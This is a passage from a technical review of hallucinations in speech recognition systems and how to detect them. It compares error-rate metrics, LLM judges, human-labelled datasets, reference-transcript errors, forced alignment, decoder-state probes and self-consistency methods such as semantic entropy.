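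This effect may be partly arithmetic, because once nearly every word is wrong, a longer invention keeps raising WER while the four scores are already close to their maximum. The effect also seems to apply to individual transcripts more than to averages. On audiobooks, the models' WERs ranged from 3% to 8% and their semantic scores from 3 to 9. On dinner parties, WERs ranged from 29% to 137% and semantic scores from 25 to 51. WER was therefore still a good guide to which recordings were harder.

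### Chosen weights and ordinary errors

Koudounas and colleagues chose the weights in SHALLOW's formulas. They count insertions most heavily because inserted words usually have the least basis in the audio, and deletions least because leaving out a word usually doesn't add false information. The sentence about the neck is a counterexample, since deleting "not" makes it false. The researchers accept that no set of weights can suit every use, and they let users change the lexical weights.

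A more basic problem is that SHALLOW scores every error, not only hallucinations. When a speaker said "queuing is something the british excel at", Whisper large-v3 wrote "kiwi means something that bridges excel ads", which is nonsense but clearly a mishearing. The table compares it with three other transcripts, two of which are inventions.

| What was said | What the model wrote | Lexical | Phonetic | Semantic |
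|---|---|---|---|---|
| "queuing is something…" | "kiwi means something…" | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| "I can not rotate my neck" | "I can rotate my neck" | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| "o my god" | "thank you" | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| an apology to queasy listeners | an introduction to a radio show | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

In these examples, the phonetic score separates the inventions from the other two errors, which makes sense because invented text need not sound like the speech. The semantic score doesn't separate them, and is lowest for the radio show. Four examples can't establish a rule, but they show why a high semantic score alone is not evidence of hallucination. It can still be a useful warning, since a doctor would want to know about the missing "not" even if it isn't called a hallucination.

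Koudounas and colleagues deliberately don't combine the four scores into a verdict, so anyone who wants a yes/no label has to add a rule. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) describes one such rule, based on WER and SHALLOW's semantic score. The researchers tuned it on 1,950 human-labelled transcripts, 142 of which contained hallucinations, then used it to label the rest of their data.

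### A language model as the judge

A language model can also compare the two texts and classify any error. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the reference transcript and the recogniser's output, and had it label the output "hallucination error", "non-hallucination error" or "no error". The hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of transcripts that get the first label.

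*Lost in Transcription* defines hallucination broadly, to include changes of meaning. In an example from its instructions, a doctor advises a patient to take paracetamol and rest, but the transcript mentions amoxicillin and immediate surgery. Similar-sounding words, bad grammar and meaningless repetition count as other kinds of error. Writing "shop" when the speaker said "store" doesn't count as an error. The test is whether the transcript keeps the meaning, which is less strict than requiring the same words.

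Atwany and colleagues used this judge to test about 20 recognisers on up to 1,000 recordings from each of several collections. The table shows results for Whisper large-v3 and a version of Wav2Vec2. The two numbers in a row can't be compared directly, because WER is a share of words and HER is a share of transcripts.

| Recordings | Whisper WER | Whisper HER | Wav2Vec2 WER | Wav2Vec2 HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
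| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.2% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Company earnings calls | 3.4% | 0.4% | 19.6% | 1.0% |
| Mock medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% | 47.9% | 13.7% |
| Legal proceedings | 18.8% | 15.4% | 32.6% | 14.8% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% | 53.0% | 22.7% |
| Speech with adversarial noise | 33.3% | 49.8% | 100.1% | 96.5% |

Whisper's WER was almost the same on medical consultations as on legal proceedings, but its HER was more than three times as high on the legal proceedings. On recordings of air traffic control, which the table leaves out, its WER was 65.3% but its HER was only 17.6%. Much of that WER came from numbers, because writing "23" counts as an error when the reference has "two three".

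The main finding concerns distribution shift, which is the difference between the speech a model learned from and the speech it has to transcribe. Atwany and colleagues often didn't know exactly what a model had learned from, so they used LibriSpeech as the starting point because most recognisers do very well on it. They measured how far each other collection was from LibriSpeech by comparing the average internal representations of the two sets of recordings. They then calculated how much HER rose between them:

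rise in HER = HER on the new collection − HER on LibriSpeech

The correlation between the distance and the rise was 0.91, slightly stronger than for WER. A low hallucination rate on audiobooks is therefore weak evidence that a system will rarely hallucinate in a court or a hospital. The result doesn't prove that unfamiliarity itself causes hallucinations, because unfamiliar recordings may also be noisier or have more people talking at once. But experiments that changed the sound of the same recordings give that explanation some support. Changing the pitch or speed raised both error rates far more than adding mild white noise did, at least for Whisper and another recogniser, SeamlessM4T.

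The reliability of these rates depends on the judge, GPT-4o mini. To test it, Atwany and colleagues had two people label each of 500 transcripts. They gave the same label 71% of the time, while GPT-4o mini agreed with human labels 60% of the time. It agreed with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 78% of the time, which suggests that the two models make some of the same mistakes. The judge's confidence scores wouldn't have helped much, since they averaged 9.8 out of 10 for its hallucination labels.

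All 500 transcripts had a word error rate (WER) above 60%, and 50 of them were artificial hallucinations made by pairing outputs with the wrong recordings. The test therefore doesn't cover one of the paper's most important claims, that transcripts with a low WER can contain dangerous hallucinations. The claim is plausible, but the human labels don't show how well the judge finds such cases.

The results for adversarial noise, which is designed to make a recogniser fail, raise another doubt. The judge found hallucinations in nearly all of Wav2Vec2's transcripts, although that model tends to produce garble instead of fluent sentences. The judge's instructions cover any words "entirely absent in the ground truth", so it may have counted garble as hallucination.

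### Labels from people who listened

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid ten annotators to listen to the recordings instead of relying on a formula or a language model. The recordings came from Earnings-22, a collection of 119 hours of calls in which companies discuss their financial results with investors. The calls are divided into 57,390 short clips, and the speakers come from 27 countries.

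Barański and colleagues ran seven recognisers on every clip: four versions of Whisper, two of Canary, and Parakeet. They calculated the word error rate between each pair of outputs, using one as the reference for the other, and chose clips for annotation from those with the most disagreement. They removed repeated phrases before this calculation so that loops wouldn't dominate the selection. The final set has 3,611 clips.

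For each clip, the annotators listened to the audio, read all seven transcripts and marked any text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the recording. They had to ignore the reference transcript that came with the collection. Two people labelled each clip, agreeing closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.87), and a third settled disagreements. This is evidence that trained listeners can apply the definition consistently, even though some cases are hard to classify on paper.

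| Recogniser | Clips with hallucinations | WER |
|---|---|---|
| CrisperWhisper | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 23.8% | 31.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 29.4% | 37.3% |
| Canary-1B-Flash | 30.4% | 110.5% |
| Canary-1B | 33.6% | 48.5% |
| Parakeet | 33.7% | 42.9% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.8% | 74.2% |

Barański and colleagues chose clips that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates of 21% to 44% don't show how often the recognisers hallucinate in normal use. The hallucinated transcripts in the sample amount to between 1.3% and 2.8% of all 57,390 clips, depending on the recogniser, so the rate across the whole collection must be at least that high. It could be higher, partly because the selection tends to miss clips where all seven recognisers wrote the same invented words, which can happen because they share many stock phrases.

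WER is a poor guide even to which recognisers hallucinate more often. Canary-1B-Flash had a WER more than twice as high as Parakeet's but hallucinated on slightly fewer clips. Its higher WER comes partly from loops, which affected 3.1% of its transcripts and 0.2% of Parakeet's.

WER also fails to separate transcripts with hallucinations from those without. Some with hallucinations had a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16, while many without hallucinations had a high WER. Short clips make this worse, because one misheard word gives a one-word clip a WER of 100%.

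Barański and colleagues tested seven automatic measures as hallucination detectors. The character error rate, which is WER calculated on letters, and SeMaScore, a measure of meaning, did best, with a ROC AUC of about 81%. WER, BERTScore and the share of inserted words scored 70% to 80%. Measures of a transcript's length or of how predictable its wording is scored 62% or less, because the hallucinations were often short and fluent.

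Combining all seven measures raised the average only to about 83%. The combined detector performed almost the same whether it was trained on the recogniser it was checking or on the other six. A detector trained on one set of recognisers may therefore work on a new recogniser, at least for similar recordings.

Language models did badly as judges, even with access to the reference transcript. On Whisper large-v3's output, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 30.1% and a recall of 62.6%, for an F1 of 40.7%. It flagged about twice as many transcripts as contained hallucinations. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged fewer, with a precision of 50.0% and a recall of 35.7%, but its F1 was almost the same at 41.6%. A detector that used the seven automatic measures had an F1 of 55.4%.

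*Lost in Transcription* also uses GPT-4o mini as its judge, so its hallucination rates could be substantially wrong. The error may not always be in the same direction, because a judge that overstates the rate on difficult earnings calls may err differently on audiobooks. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of hallucination. An annotator who hears no basis for a stray "okay" marks it as a hallucination, while a judge looking for invented information may ignore it. Both language models are well behind the best current ones, which might do better.

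GPT-4o mini rated the severity of the hallucinations that the annotators marked. It classed most of those from Parakeet, CrisperWhisper and Whisper large-v3 as minor insertions, but more than a quarter as severe. For Whisper large-v2 and the two Canary models, it classed more than 38% as severe. These shares are only a rough indication, given how GPT-4o mini performed as a detector.

### How good is the human record?

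All these comparisons except the HALAS labels, which came from listening to the audio, assume that the reference transcript is right. The HALAS annotators often found that the transcripts supplied with Earnings-22 were wrong, and the person who settled disagreements had to check and correct all of them. Difficult clips probably have more such mistakes than the rest of the collection, because audio that is hard for seven recognisers is likely to be hard for a human transcriber too.

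Mistakes are also common in reference transcripts of easier recordings. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) checked VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of speeches from the European Parliament. They flagged a reference transcript wherever four recognisers all contradicted it in the same way. This happened in 40% of the clips and affected about 3% of the words. In a part of the collection that people had corrected, 93% of the flags matched their corrections.

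The reference often mistakenly leaves out "thank you" when a speaker begins with "Thank you, Mr President". A recogniser that correctly transcribes those words is then penalised for two insertions. A checker that trusts the reference is also likely to flag them, because "thank you" is one of the most common hallucinations in HALAS.

A faulty reference can also make a bad recogniser look good. Of the 11 recognisers that Lebryk and colleagues tested, the six with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli reproduced between 18% and 30% of the mistakes in the references. Those with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. The leading models seem to have learned to recognise VoxPopuli clips and transcribe them the way its references do. When Lebryk and colleagues added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of a clip, five of the six mostly stopped reproducing the mistakes.

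In another experiment, the researchers silenced the part of a recording in which the speaker said a number. On LibriSpeech, the top models still wrote the exact number about 40% of the time. Nothing in the edited audio supports that number, so it is a hallucination by the usual definition, but WER counts it as correct because it matches the reference transcript. Some of these answers may be good guesses from the rest of the sentence. However, several models did slightly better on the public collections than on new recordings of the same type, which guessing from context doesn't easily explain.

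The obvious remedy is to correct the references. In February 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* introduced cleaned transcripts for VoxPopuli and Earnings-22. According to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, the best system on the new version had a WER of 2.3%, compared with 4.2% for Whisper large-v3. When error rates are that low, mistakes in 3% of the reference words could matter more than the differences between recognisers.

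Corrections can't solve every problem, because one recording can have more than one correct transcript. Mansoor and colleagues made two for each of their English dictations, one with the script the speaker was supposed to read and one with the words actually spoken, including repetitions and slips. The two differed by 4.2% of words. Measured against the script, Google's Gemini had a WER of 6.9% on speech from a quiet room, but only 3.9% with a setting that removes fillers and false starts. The improvement came largely from deleting words the speaker had said. Someone dictating an email wants those deletions, but they could be a serious fault in a court record.

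The choice of reference transcript matters even more for people who stutter. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) therefore calculates two word error rates, one against a verbatim transcript and one against what the speaker intended to say. If a speaker says "I I I want", a recogniser that writes "I" three times is faithful to the recording, but a checker using the intended transcript would count two invented words.

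Spelling also complicates the comparison in some languages. For *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026), experienced transcribers corrected the output of recognisers and kept any valid spelling. Their corrections differed from the original human transcripts by an average WER of 20.4%, even though both were human-approved records of the same speech. Most of the difference came from spelling, but some came from mistakes in the originals and from ambiguous audio.

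For some recordings, nobody can write a reliable reference. In HALAS, 14% of the examples were inaudible even to the person who made the final decision. A recogniser usually outputs text for such clips, and a listener who can't make out the words may be unable to tell whether that text is a recognition error or a hallucination.

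## Checking a transcript against the audio alone

Outside tests, a checker usually has no human transcript and has to compare the recogniser's output with the audio. Researchers call this reference-free detection because it uses no reference transcript, though the detector may still use the recording or the recogniser's internal calculations.

A second recogniser could transcribe the same recording, but it may make the same mistake. For a collection called HALAS, Barański and colleagues had people label the output of seven recognisers. Thirteen words and phrases, including "you", "okay" and "thank you", appeared among the hallucinations of all seven. Some recognisers are also trained on transcripts written by others. Zolkepli notes that Nvidia trained recent versions of Canary and Parakeet on a collection that includes Whisper's transcripts. Nvidia filters out known hallucinations first,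 but the newer systems may still make some of the same errors as Whisper.

Researchers who build synthetic voices face a related problem when they test a voice by having a recogniser transcribe it. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) cites a finding by Luo and Wan that the recogniser can hide a voice's mistakes by writing the intended words instead of the spoken ones. The paper studies the opposite error, in which the voice pronounces a rare word correctly but the recogniser gets it wrong. A clip is therefore worth listening to when two recognisers disagree, though a matching transcript from both doesn't prove that it is right.

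A second recogniser with a different design is probably a more independent check. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 and Conformer-CTC on 8,732 clips of street sounds. Conformer-CTC assigns a piece of text or a blank to each short slice of audio instead of composing a sentence. Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%.

### Recordings without speech

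A recording without speech is the easiest to check, because any word in its transcript is a hallucination. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such inputs. The same phrases recurred, including acknowledgements such as "thank you", subtitle endings such as "thank you for watching", fillers, notes of applause and imitations of animal noises. Zolkepli, who reused the resulting list, counts 30,407 phrases in the full list and 294 in a selection called the "Bag of Hallucinations".

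Some invented transcripts are less predictable. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) lists "i'm the best" as the transcript of a rooster, "the train is coming up" for a car horn, and "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog.

Later papers give very different rates for the same version of Whisper, partly because they count different things. Three of them used UrbanSound8K, the collection of street sounds in Wang and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues counted any output at all and got 99.97%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala got 76.08% because they first discarded the text wherever Whisper's estimated probability of "no speech" was above 60%.

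In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 95.98%. They counted every clip that passed Whisper's standard filter as a hallucination, without looking at the text. The filter discards a clip only if the no-speech probability is above 60% and Whisper's confidence score for its words is also low. More clips pass this filter than would pass if either condition were enough to discard them.

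The measured hallucination rate depends as much on the choice of recordings as on the definition. With the same filter, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a rate of 44.25% on ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and 21.35% on part of FSD50K, another collection. The rate also varies with the length of the clip. Zolkepli searched several collections for loops and for words written where a voice detector found no speech. These signs appeared in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which comes from YouTube, but in 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech. GigaSpeech also includes YouTube audio, but its makers cut the recordings to the parts with speech, and a test on such clips will understate the problem.

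Even in this easy case, the labels can be wrong. The blog post *AED Hallucinations* describes a detector that seemed to miss five hallucinations in clips labelled as non-speech. All five clips turned out to contain speech, such as somebody saying "Michael", and the recogniser had transcribed it correctly.

### Finding out that nobody is speaking

In normal use, no one tells the program in advance that a recording contains no speech. A voice activity detector, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech, can help identify such recordings. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for one detector, Silero, on ESC-50, so it would mistake about 39% of the clips for speech.

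Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had more success with the detector in WhisperX, a program built around Whisper. Across their three collections, it reduced the average hallucination rate from 47.2% to 5.24%, and didn't reject any clips in two audiobook tests. The two findings may be compatible, because a clip that gets past the detector leads to a hallucination only if Whisper then writes something. Audiobooks are easy to recognise as speech, so those tests don't show what happens to a faint voice in a noisy room.

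A list of stock phrases is a weaker check. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built one from part of ESC-50 and deleted any matching text, but the rate on the street sounds fell only from 76.08% to 75.41%. Wang and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed 55.2% of those sounds as "so". A list with that word would probably have done much better, but it would also have deleted the word from real speech.

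Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on real recordings without a voice, and 53.6% of what it wrote exactly matched a phrase on a much longer list. On clips with speech from the same collection, about 20% still did. Zolkepli concludes that a list works only once something else has shown that the audio contains no speech. But at that point a program could delete all the text without using a list.

A recogniser can also score well on a test with only empty recordings by never outputting any text. When Wang and colleagues retrained Whisper's whole decoder on noise, its hallucination rate fell to 0.01%, but its word error rate on audiobooks rose to 100%. They got a far better result by retraining only three of each decoder layer's 20 attention heads, which control what earlier information the decoder uses. The hallucination rate was then 15.51%, and the word error rate on clear audiobooks rose only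 from 2.12% to 2.19%.

Zolkepli found the same trade-off among five existing versions of Whisper. The version that wrote least over noise recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a voice repeated something. A low hallucination rate on recordings without speech is therefore meaningful only alongside a test of how well the model transcribes speech.

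### Matching the words to the sound

Recognisers also add words when transcribing real speech. All the HALAS clips contain speech, because the annotators excluded recordings without it. To check such a transcript, a program has to test whether each word fits the sound.

Forced alignment does this in four steps:

1. The program converts the transcript into the sequence of speech sounds or letters that it should produce.
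2. An acoustic model divides the recording into short slices and estimates how well each slice matches each possible sound.
3. The program finds the best way to spread the expected sequence over the slices, keeping everything in order.
4. It reports where each word starts and stops, and how well the sound there matches the word.

*TeLeS* (2024) uses the start and stop times to help estimate how far to trust each word of a transcript. *Automatic Assessment of Oral Reading Accuracy for Reading Diagnostics* (2023) uses a closely related technique to check whether people read a text aloud correctly. It scores each word and averages the scores for the whole utterance. A reading test looks for errors in the speech because the text is known to be right, whereas here the speech is fixed and any errors are in the text.

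The alignment is "forced" because the program has to place every word somewhere in the audio, including words nobody said. If a recogniser writes "thank you" when the speaker said "o my god", the aligner has to stretch "thank you" over those sounds, and the match should be poor. *FuseAlign* (2026) warns that an invented word can also be matched to audio that belongs to the correct words around it, so those words may look wrong too.

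Averaging the word scores in a sentence can hide a single invented word. If 12 correct words each score 0.9 and one invented word scores 0.1, the average is about 0.84, only slightly below the 0.9 the sentence would score without the invented word. Noise or an unfamiliar accent could easily lower the average by as much.

A cruder check is to divide the number of characters in the transcript by the length of the recording in seconds. English speech usually produces about 15 characters per second. "Thank you for watching" has 22 characters including spaces, so if it appears as the transcript of a half-second clip, the rate is 44 characters per second, faster than anyone talks. Over a ten-second clip, the same phrase gives 2.2 characters per second, which a slow speaker with long pauses could produce. The check can therefore detect loops and text packed into short clips, but not a short invention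 in a long clip.

Both checks did poorly on real calls. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, June 2026) tested them on Whisper large-v3's transcripts in HALAS. Characters per second had a ROC AUC of 68.2% and forced alignment 60.8%. Predictability of the wording scored 66.0%. Repetition scored 50.3%, probably because only 18 of the 3,611 transcripts contained loops.

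The list of stock phrases works much better with a human transcript to check against. A detector that flagged every transcript containing a listed phrase had a ROC AUC of 53.8%. People on business calls often do say "thank you", so a listed phrase may be real speech. When the detector flagged a phrase only if it was missing from the human transcript, the ROC AUC was 77.6%.

### Reading the decoder's internal states

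When the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 generates a token, each of its decoder's 32 layers produces a state, a list of 1,280 numbers that depends on both the audio and the words so far. These states don't appear in the transcript, but a small classifier called a probe can check them for signs of hallucination.

To build a probe, researchers run the recogniser on clips that people have already labelled and save the states. They then reduce the states for each transcript to a list of fixed length, either by averaging over all the tokens or by keeping only the state at the final token, which marks the end. The simplest probe computes

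P(hallucination) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the human labels. After that, the probe can score a new transcript without a human record of what was said.

*Beyond Transcription*, by Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, shows how well this can work on easy cases. They collected 400 clips of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper transcribed as coherent words. A probe on any of Whisper's decoder layers from 10 to 28 separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. The decoder therefore contained the information that nobody was speaking even while it wrote a sentence.

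They also report that a probe on layer 22 identified "hallucinations" in audiobook transcripts with 93.4% accuracy. This result is easy to misread because the labels came from word error rate, so a badly misheard sentence would count as a hallucination. The probe only had to distinguish transcripts without errors from those with the most errors, because the test left out everything in between.

The human labels in HALAS provide a harder and more relevant test. Jasiński and colleagues put simple probes on every layer of Whisper's decoder and found that the middle layers worked best, with a ROC AUC of 81% to 82%. Averaging the decoder's states over the whole transcript worked better than taking the maximum of each component. They conclude that a hallucination shifts the states throughout a transcript instead of causing a brief spike.

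They then replaced the simple probe with a small neural network that processes the sequence of states forwards and backwards. The network reached an F1 of 62.1% on the HALAS test clips, compared with 53.1% for an earlier detector that used only the final token's state from one layer.

The paper also reports an F1 score of 65.5% for the network and in one place calls it a test result. But it comes from cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly trained the network on four-fifths of the training clips and checked it on the rest. They used the same checks to choose the network's settings, which tends to inflate the score.

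### With and without a human transcript

Jasiński and colleagues compared this detector with two others. One used many small decision trees to combine text measures such as word error rate and characters per second. The other was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, with a prompt that explained the difference between a hallucination and a mishearing. They tested each one with the human transcript and then without it.

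| Detector | Human transcript? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text measures | yes | 54.4% | 74.1% | 62.8% |
| Text measures | no | – | – | 37.7% |
| Language model | yes | – | – | 58.7% |
| Language model | no | – | – | 32.8% |
| Decoder states | no | 58.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| Text measures and decoder states | yes | 71.0% | 65.7% | 68.3% |

The results imply that roughly 15% of the test transcripts contained hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every transcript would have an F1 of about 26%. Without a human transcript, the text measures and the language model did not score much higher.

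The drop in the language model's score is unsurprising, because the model never received the audio and could only judge whether the wording looked suspicious. When it had the human transcript, its score depended heavily on the prompt. The score rose from 49.3% to 56.2% when the researchers added Whisper's stock phrases, and to 58.7% when they added ten examples.

Without a human transcript, the decoder-state detector did about as well as the text measures that used one. The difference between 62.1% and 62.8% is too small to matter in a test with only about 110 hallucinated transcripts. Combining the two gave the best result, 68.3%. The combination still needs a human transcript, so researchers can use it to evaluate a recogniser but not to check a new recording.

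The detector's precision would fall where hallucinations are rarer. On the test clips, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the correct transcripts. At that rate, if 2% of transcripts contained hallucinations, which is more realistic for ordinary calls, only about one flag in seven would be right. The actual share may be higher, because recordings easier than those in HALAS should cause fewer false alarms.

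All three methods caught the same 39% of the hallucinations, mostly inventions of several words: the text measures and the language model, which both used the human transcript, and the decoder-state detector. All three missed another 12%, almost all of them single function words such as "was" and "the". Most such additions do little harm, but one can sometimes change a sentence's meaning. The decoder-state detector did better on longer clips, catching 75% of the hallucinations in clips over eight seconds.

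### Replaying the transcript without the audio

A probe may learn which words are usually invented instead of whether the audio supports them. *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?* examines a similar problem in text, using probes on language models that answer questions from supplied documents. In a test on financial questions, 80.6% of a probe's improvement over its baseline was available from the answer alone, without the document. A speech probe could likewise learn to flag "thank you" as invented even when the speaker said it.

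*Residual Stream Contrast*, a 2026 paper on Whisper, describes a more direct test of whether the transcript depended on the audio. Whisper first transcribes the recording normally. The program then feeds the finished transcript back through the decoder one token at a time, together with the real audio, and records the internal states. It repeats this with the same words and blank audio, then measures how much the states changed between the two runs.

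Replacing the audio with blank audio should change Whisper's internal states much more if someone said "thank you for watching" than if Whisper wrote it over music because the phrase is common in its training data. The words are identical in both runs, so the difference has to come from the audio. The method needs no training on labelled hallucinations.

On a strictly selected set of 325 examples, the test had a ROC AUC of 94.8%. It caught 82.2% of the hallucinations at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the correct transcripts. On a larger set of 1,663 examples, compared with Whisper's average confidence in its words, the test had a ROC AUC 5.1 percentage points higher and caught 18.6 percentage points more of the hallucinations at the same false alarm rate.

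The results are promising, but the set of 325 examples is small. The 94.8% also can't be compared directly with the 85.0% that Jasiński and colleagues' decoder-state detector reached, because that detector was tested on the harder HALAS recordings. Running both methods on the same clips would show which is better.

The test is also limited by design, because a transcript can depend on the audio without being faithful to it. When Whisper writes "dog, dog, dog, dog" for a barking dog, the words probably do depend on the sound, although nobody said them. The opposite error is also possible, because the last words of a phrase such as "at the end of the day" are so predictable that the audio may hardly affect them, even when the speaker says every one.

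### Access to the recogniser

Decoder-state detectors and the replay test both require access to the recogniser's internal calculations. Anyone can get that access by running an open model such as Whisper on their own computer, but a commercial service may return only the text. Even an open model can be hard to inspect. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, software that companies use to run models for many users, lacks the settings for Whisper's own filters, such as the "no speech" threshold.

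A trained detector also works only with the recogniser it was built for. Another model has different layers and its internal values have different meanings, so researchers have to collect those values and train a new probe, which may be less accurate. On audiobooks, Glazer and colleagues' probe for separating good transcripts from bad ones was 93.4% accurate with Whisper but only 70.2% with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. For models of that kind, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* uses the model's attention to the audio instead.

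A detector may also fail on new kinds of sound. Aparin and colleagues trained probes on Whisper's audio encoder to predict which non-speech clips would get past Whisper's filter. With the small version of Whisper, probes trained on one collection of noises had an average ROC AUC of 75% on that collection but 46% on another, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on several collections together raised the 46% to 75%.

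Barański and colleagues trained simple decoder probes on business calls from HALAS, then tested them on speech to which researchers had added other sounds. The best probe's F1 was 56.1% on HALAS and 77.3% on the altered speech. The second test was easier, partly because it counted any inserted word as a hallucination, but the result shows that a detector trained on real calls can work on other recordings.

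Forced alignment and characters per second need only the recording and the text, so they work with any recogniser, including a commercial service. On HALAS, however, they were among the weaker detectors.

### When context overrides the sound

Even with full access to a recogniser, a checker may not get a faithful account of the audio. Experiments by Glazer and colleagues suggest that Whisper's encoder, like its decoder, adds some expectations about language. Comparing a transcript with the encoder's output may therefore not test it against the sound alone.

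One test used 700 sentences spoken by a speech synthesiser, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one. In one sentence, the voice says "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 sentences and Qwen2-Audio in 251.

To find the source of these errors, the researchers replaced the activity in selected parts of the model with what white noise produces there. If the model then wrote the spoken word, the replaced part had probably been pushing it towards the expected word. Changes to Whisper's encoder corrected 130 of its 153 errors, and changes to its decoder corrected 126. Many errors could therefore be corrected in either place, which suggests that expectations about meaning already affect the encoder.

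The researchers chose the sentences to mislead the models, so the 22% error rate is a poor guide to ordinary speech. They also tried changes throughout the encoder and decoder, so some of the corrections may have been luck. Still, since most of the errors could be corrected, the model must have kept information about the sound of the right word. But a checker that relies on the encoder's output may find support for "rice" that isn't in the recording. A separate acoustic model would at least not inherit that particular error.

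Written context can mislead a model too. *Mechanistic Insights into Audio-Language Models for Impaired Speech* studies how the model Gemma-4-E2B transcribes people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech unclear. The model could do worse when the prompt included clinical information about the speaker than when it received only the audio. Replacing one of its internal states with the corresponding state from the audio-only run removed 57% to 60% of the difference in word error rate. Giving a second model the draft transcript and asking whether it matches the recording therefore calls for caution, because the draft is also written context and could lead the model to make the same mistakes.

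## What repeated runs and confidence scores can show

A user who has nothing to check an output against can still run the model again and compare the results, or look at the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Comparing runs relies on two assumptions. Output based on something, such as a fact learned in training or a sound in a recording, should come out much the same each time, and invented output should change between runs because nothing ties it to one version. If both assumptions hold, variation is a sign of invention. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a user could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing the right one.

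If the first premise fails, the check raises false alarms about correct output. If the second fails, it misses inventions.

### Comparing answers by meaning

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a language model gives "footballer" a high probability because its training data mentions him often. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally probable, so the model may produce a different one each time.

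SelfCheckGPT tested whether comparing repeated responses can reveal hallucinations, using 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators labelled the 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more versions of each passage. In the most accurate form of the check, ChatGPT answered whether each of the 20 versions supported a given sentence. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 versions don't support a sentence and 6 do, it scores 0.70.

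Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. Guessing would give 73%, the share of sentences with errors. The check reached 93.4%, compared with 83.2% for a score based on the average probability of GPT-3's words. Replacing the 20 versions with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article gave almost the same result, 93.6%. But the Wikipedia paragraph did better on a harder task, finding completely invented sentences in passages that were partly right, where it scored 65.3% and the repeated versions 53.2%.

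For short answers, the best-known measure of variation is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, draw ten answers to a question and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about France's capital. The formula is

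semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in the group. Suppose a chatbot is asked ten times when a company was founded, and answers 1987 six times, 1978 three times and 1991 once. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

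The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers give 2.30 nats, and ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, separated wrong answers from right ones with an average ROC AUC of 79.0% across 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy calculated from the exact wording reached only 69.1%, because it treats a rephrased answer as a different one. Grouping by meaning can still flag a correct answer. In one case, a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", and the program put these in separate groups.

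Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for only one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulations: claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant in one run and a wrong one in the next. The researchers say the method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

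### Wrong answers that repeat

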